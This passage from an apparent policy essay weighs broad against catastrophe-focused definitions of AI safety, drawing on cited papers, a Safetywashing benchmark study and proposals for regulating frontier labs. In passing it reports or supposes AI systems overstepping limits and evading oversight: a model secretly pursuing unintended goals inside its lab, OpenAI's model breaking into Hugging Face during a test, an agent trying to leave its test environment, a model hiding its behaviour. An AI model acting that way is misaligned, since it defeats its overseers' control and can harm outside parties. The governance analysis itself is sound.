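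Other results that look like displacement have other possible explanations. The EU's code of practice demoted discrimination, but there was a legal argument for doing so. EU lawmakers later delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, after the duties on general-purpose models had taken effect, officially because technical standards for those uses were not ready.

In Britain, by contrast, rules on deepfakes came first. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised, in the same sentence, binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made creating such deepfakes of adults a crime in 2025, and within months of the Grok scandal it took steps towards rules on chatbots. The promised bill on powerful models was still stalled in mid-2026. Ministers had reportedly delayed it partly to stay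 in step with Washington, a reason unrelated to deepfakes.

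## One broad definition or a separate one for catastrophe

Even if work on one kind of harm never took money or staff from work on the other, researchers and governments would still have to decide whether both belong to one subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

### The case for breadth

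Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin by asking what a definition of AI safety should achieve. They want it to explain why the field's typical projects belong together and to help reduce harm from AI.

Critics of limiting AI safety to catastrophic risks argue that this definition describes the field badly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to harms of any size. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. A method for preventing one may well prevent the other.

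Their argument about reducing harm has two premises and a conclusion:

- People will prevent the most harm if they choose projects and experts solely by how much harm each can prevent.
- A field that deals only with catastrophe gives other work a lower priority automatically, whatever its merit.
- Such a field will therefore probably prevent less harm overall.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to gatekeeping. Two teams might run similar experiments on a current model, but only the team that added a claim about future systems would count as doing AI safety. They think labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on both kinds of harm should share journals and conferences. Some readers may worry that work on catastrophe would then lose its priority. They reply that it would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it does not.

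The first premise is hard to apply because nobody knows how to compare such different projects. Suppose one project would certainly prevent 100 deaths from dosing errors, while another would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million. The disaster project would save 1,000 lives on average. If the true reduction were one in 100 million, it would save only ten. No experiment can show which estimate is right, so a funder who wanted proven results would choose the dosing project. Reserving some money for catastrophe is crude, but it may work better than a comparison based on guesses.

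In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) takes a broad view of AI safety. He draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems. He was replying to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, which defined the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that a reliable model can be part of an unsafe system. For example, someone who wants to persecute a minority can do great harm with a highly accurate face recognition program. He adds that a system can be safe even if its model is unreliable. An AI weather forecast may often be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

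The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all the systems in which people will use it. Dobbe therefore concludes that nobody can call such a model safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He recommends simpler tools for many critical settings. He also thinks developers who know about a malfunction should not leave ordinary users to spot it.

The system safety view can cover some catastrophes too. A lab that tests an unreleased model is a system, with staff, access permissions, network connections and a way to stop the test. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the developer has no control over a terrorist's surroundings and can only limit what the model provides. DNA suppliers and the police are also part of the system, as a system safety engineer could point out, but these safeguards sometimes fail, so there is still good reason to test the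 model by itself.

### Catastrophe from smaller harms

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the separation between everyday harm and catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" account, a superintelligent system causes one sudden, overwhelming event. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

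The argument has three premises. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another. AI can damage several of them at once, through manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights. Systems weakened this way are less able to absorb a shock. If all three premises are true, some harms usually called social or ethical can contribute to an existential catastrophe, and anyone who studies only superintelligence will miss them.

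Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents, and financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Years of deepfakes have left people unwilling to trust one another or the authorities, so governments struggle to restore order. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

Some invented numbers show how such a build-up could work. Suppose an attack on the power grid leads to lasting collapse only if backup equipment, staff who can run the grid by hand and public trust in official instructions all fail. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail in one attack in 1,000. If years of smaller harms raise each failure rate to one in two, all three fail in one attack in eight. An attack is then 125 times as likely to cause collapse, although no single change looked catastrophic.

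One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example only partly helps, because the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the account is complex but considers this realistic, and proposes simulations and monitoring for early warning signs. At present the scenario shows that such a catastrophe is conceivable, but does not establish how likely it is. Kasirzadeh also does not claim that every social harm has existential implications, so a wrong dose would not qualify merely because AI caused it.

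### The case for a separate category

The philosopher Bostrom gave an early version of the opposing argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). People developed their institutions and habits for managing danger by trial and error, in response to disasters they survived. These may not work against human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Preventing extinction also benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little prevention. Bostrom concluded that societies must anticipate such dangers and act before any harm occurs, even at considerable cost.

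This argument is strong, but people often apply it too broadly. Bostrom's examples of disasters people learned from include Chernobyl, Bhopal and both world wars. His reasoning therefore supports a separate category for extinction and permanent collapse, but not for California's threshold of 50 deaths or OpenAI's threshold in the thousands. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably, which makes this limit easy to overlook. There may be other reasons to set a lower threshold. For instance, an engineered virus could spread faster than any regulator could investigate the first cases.

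Supporters of a separate category also argue that no existing body is responsible for the worst dangers. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, accepts that cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from frontier models are real and that government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

Some dangers also arise before there is a product to regulate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. A system that secretly pursued goals its developers did not intend could do damage before it had any customers.

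The last argument is about priorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks lend fairly are different problems and need different names. Albergotti agrees in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), and compares AI safety to the work of the US workplace safety regulator, which protects workers from physical harm. If that regulator also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, check products and cut carbon emissions, it would have too much to do. He also fears that political fights over diversity will damage work on the risk of biological weapons if both are called AI safety.

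Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, sees a similar problem at international summits, where a wide agenda can dilute attention and lead to shallow discussion. He proposes holding specialised meetings alongside broad ones.

Defenders of breadth can answer that a broad word does not require a single agency. "Health" covers both cancer and broken legs, yet hospitals have separate departments. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that visible short-term safety gains can win lasting support for work on existential risk, and that aviation safety improved gradually as inspectors learned from failures. The aviation example does not answer Bostrom, because the industry survived every crash it learned from.

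Each side also says its own meaning came first. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that AI safety had always included many issues and that the UK's institute had tried to narrow it. *Alignment and safety part one*, by a founding research director of that institute, gives almost the opposite history, in which people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some later promoted the term "AI existential safety" because the original had become too diluted.

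Both accounts may be partly right. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes three research communities that each formed around a different danger: extinction, inequality and physical accidents. Members of each could sincerely believe that outsiders had changed the subject. The history of the word does not settle how people should use it now.

The case for one research field depends partly on whether methods that work on today's harms will also work on much more capable systems, and neither side yet has the evidence to answer that question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats existential safety as a separate goal but expects some present-day methods to help with it. A method that stopped working on more powerful systems could be worse than useless, because it would give people false confidence. Harding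 and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that experiments on current models help with future ones only if the two are alike enough.

### When better products count as safety

A broad definition may also let companies present ordinary product improvements as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that, of any two models, the more capable always ranked as safer.

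The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers in 80 test conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Researchers often treat both as measures of alignment with human preferences. For comparison, benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

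Ren and colleagues propose limiting AI safety research to goals that researchers can separate from general gains in ability. This would probably exclude much work on dosing errors. One of their 12 ability benchmarks, MedQA, consists of medical exam questions, so a model that learned more pharmacology would count as more capable rather than safer.

That seems a sensible rule for choosing which research to fund, because companies have commercial reasons to improve general ability anyway. But it is a poor rule for a medicines regulator, because a patient who gets the right dose is equally safe whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger model.

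Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the same accusation about the narrow definition, warning that if safety means only future catastrophe, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective rules. Companies can misuse either definition, so outsiders would do better to ask which harms have decreased and by how much.

### Five cases

The table applies both views to five cases. In the lending case, many lenders use the same credit model, which underestimates how many borrowers will default, and they all lose money at the same time. The entries refer mainly to Britain, but the relevant laws in the two cases about frontier models are American and European.

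| Case | Who has a duty | Who has power | Who has evidence | Who can act before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong dose | The maker has duties under device law, but only if it claims a medical purpose | The developer; the MHRA if the chatbot is a device | The developer has the answers, and doctors see some of the patients | The developer; the MHRA can usually only warn |
| Many lenders fail through one model | Each lender, for its own loans | The FCA and the PRA over lenders; the Treasury can bring a critical supplier under oversight | Each lender knows its own losses; the supplier knows its customers | Regulators, if they know who shares the model |
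| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Large developers, under state and EU law | The developer; the European Commission within the EU | The developer, state testing institutes and security services | The developer, and the Commission if it learns of the danger in time |
| A model acts against its developer before release | Large developers, largely under frameworks they write themselves | Mainly the developer | Almost only the developer | Mainly the developer |
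| A profession gradually loses skill | Professionals and employers, for individual competence; nobody for the overall trend | Professional regulators and training bodies | Many employers hold small pieces of it | Training bodies, if somebody measures the decline |

A new definition of AI safety would not change anything in the table for the wrong dose. The MHRA already treats such an error as a safety failure, but there is a gap in its powers that only a change in device law or a new duty on developers would close.

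The label also matters little in the lending case, because a wave of bad loans threatens financial stability whether or not anyone calls it an AI safety problem. Regulators have legal powers over most of the firms involved, but they may not know which lenders share a model. The Treasury might also consider a small supplier of credit models too minor to designate, even if twenty lenders relied on it.

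Both definitions cover help with a biological weapon. The dispute is over how good a developer's precautions must be. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. In California, a developer could comply with the law by following a weak framework that it wrote itself. The EU comes closer, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them.

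The gap is most serious for the unreleased model, because the developer holds nearly all the power and evidence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found in April 2025 that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

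*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three remaining weaknesses in rules for frontier AI. Laws that apply when a company "deploys" a model or puts it on the market may not make clear whether they cover internal use. A company may keep changing a model after assessing it. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice a problem, because internal use leaves few public signs. Activity inside a lab can still harm an outside company, as when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test.

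The loss of professional skill is the one case where a broader definition would clearly help, because it would give someone a reason to look for it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, and compared bowel examinations they did without AI before and after the centres introduced it to help find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, some patients will later develop cancers that an examination could have prevented, but there may be no single incident to report.

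Loss of skill also fits Kasirzadeh's account, since a society whose experts can no longer work without AI will cope badly when the AI fails. Under the catastrophic definition, loss of skill probably wouldn't count until it had become a crisis.

### Dividing the responsibility

Britain already has a version of a central risk function, one of the proposed remedies. DSIT's team monitors AI risks across sectors but cannot order anyone to act. A stronger team could collect data from every regulator, add up errors that come from the same model, and assign each neglected problem to a named body. It would avoid the overload that Albergotti describes if it handed work out instead of trying to do everything itself. But regulators and companies would have to give it data, and ministers would have to settle disputes about who should act.

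Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* proposes something similar for accumulative risk, with bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. For decisive risk, it recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, including international monitoring comparable to controls on nuclear weapons. The paper argues for connecting the two kinds of harm but recommends different institutions for each. This is close to Hung's proposal, although Hung starts from the dangers of too broad an agenda.

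Central monitoring would do little about an unreleased model unless someone could inspect the company developing it. Lawmakers could make inspection easier by regulating the company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A duty on the company could apply before it had a product to sell. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* discusses a permanent supervisor with the power to delay, change or reverse a model's deployment.

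A self-regulatory organisation would give industry a larger role. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American body that sets and enforces rules for stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry and uses its expertise. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body for AI. In the version Lawfare describes, a government agency would supervise the organisation, and every frontier developer would have to follow its rules. Critics fear that the organisation would fall under industry control or produce stifling rules, though according to Lawfare, careful design can limit both dangers. Industry control seems the bigger worry for AI, because a handful of frontier labs could easily agree on rules that suited them all, whereas FINRA oversees more than 3,000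 firms.

These proposals all treat frontier developers as a separate group. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this is one of the few ideas on which industry and government have mostly agreed. A law can create such a group without changing what "AI safety" means.

Legislators could also require developers to inform sector regulators. If a lab found that a new version of its model often gave wrong doses to people with kidney disease, it would have to tell the medicines regulator, even if the model was not a medical device. The same rule could require a lab to warn financial regulators before it changed or withdrew a model that many banks relied on. This duty would address the imbalance of evidence in the first two cases without classifying every chatbot as a medical device.

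The duty to report known errors could easily produce too many reports or too few. A lab required to report every known error to every relevant regulator in every country would send thousands of reports that nobody read. If the law covered only "serious" errors, the lab would decide what counted, as it now does with many catastrophic risks. A single office could receive the reports and pass them on. Regulators would also need to set clear triggers, such as an error rate above a stated level for a particular group of patients. Labs might avoid running tests whose results they could have to report, so the duty would work best alongside compulsory tests.

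Shared incident reporting would help outsiders find problems that developers missed. Kasirzadeh suggests an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, in which everyone would classify causes the same way. In the American aviation system, pilots send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days. People are more willing to admit mistakes when the regulator promises not to punish them and a separate agency collects the reports.

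An AI incident database could accept reports of a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, a credit model that a bank withdrew and an AI agent that tried to leave its test environment. These reports would partly answer Bostrom's objection, because people can learn from a near miss even when they could not survive the full disaster. But early failures may not resemble the one that matters most, especially if a more capable model hides its behaviour. Loss of skill would also rarely appear in the database, so professional bodies would have to test people regularly without their AI tools to find it.

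Joint testing would combine the state institutes' technical skill with regulators' knowledge of real settings. AISI might help the MHRA test a chatbot on realistic medication lists, both alone and in use by patients and pharmacists. That would partly answer Dobbe's objection that tests of a model cannot establish safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that much of the expertise needed to reduce harm lies outside the companies that build models. It cites work against child sexual abuse material, in which organisations with different skills share infrastructure, which makes companies more accountable and lowers costs.

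AISI would still need the developer's permission to access unreleased models, and the MHRA has no power to obtain access to a general chatbot for AISI. Joint tests could begin with models that labs already share, but a lab could withdraw after a bad result unless the law required it to continue.
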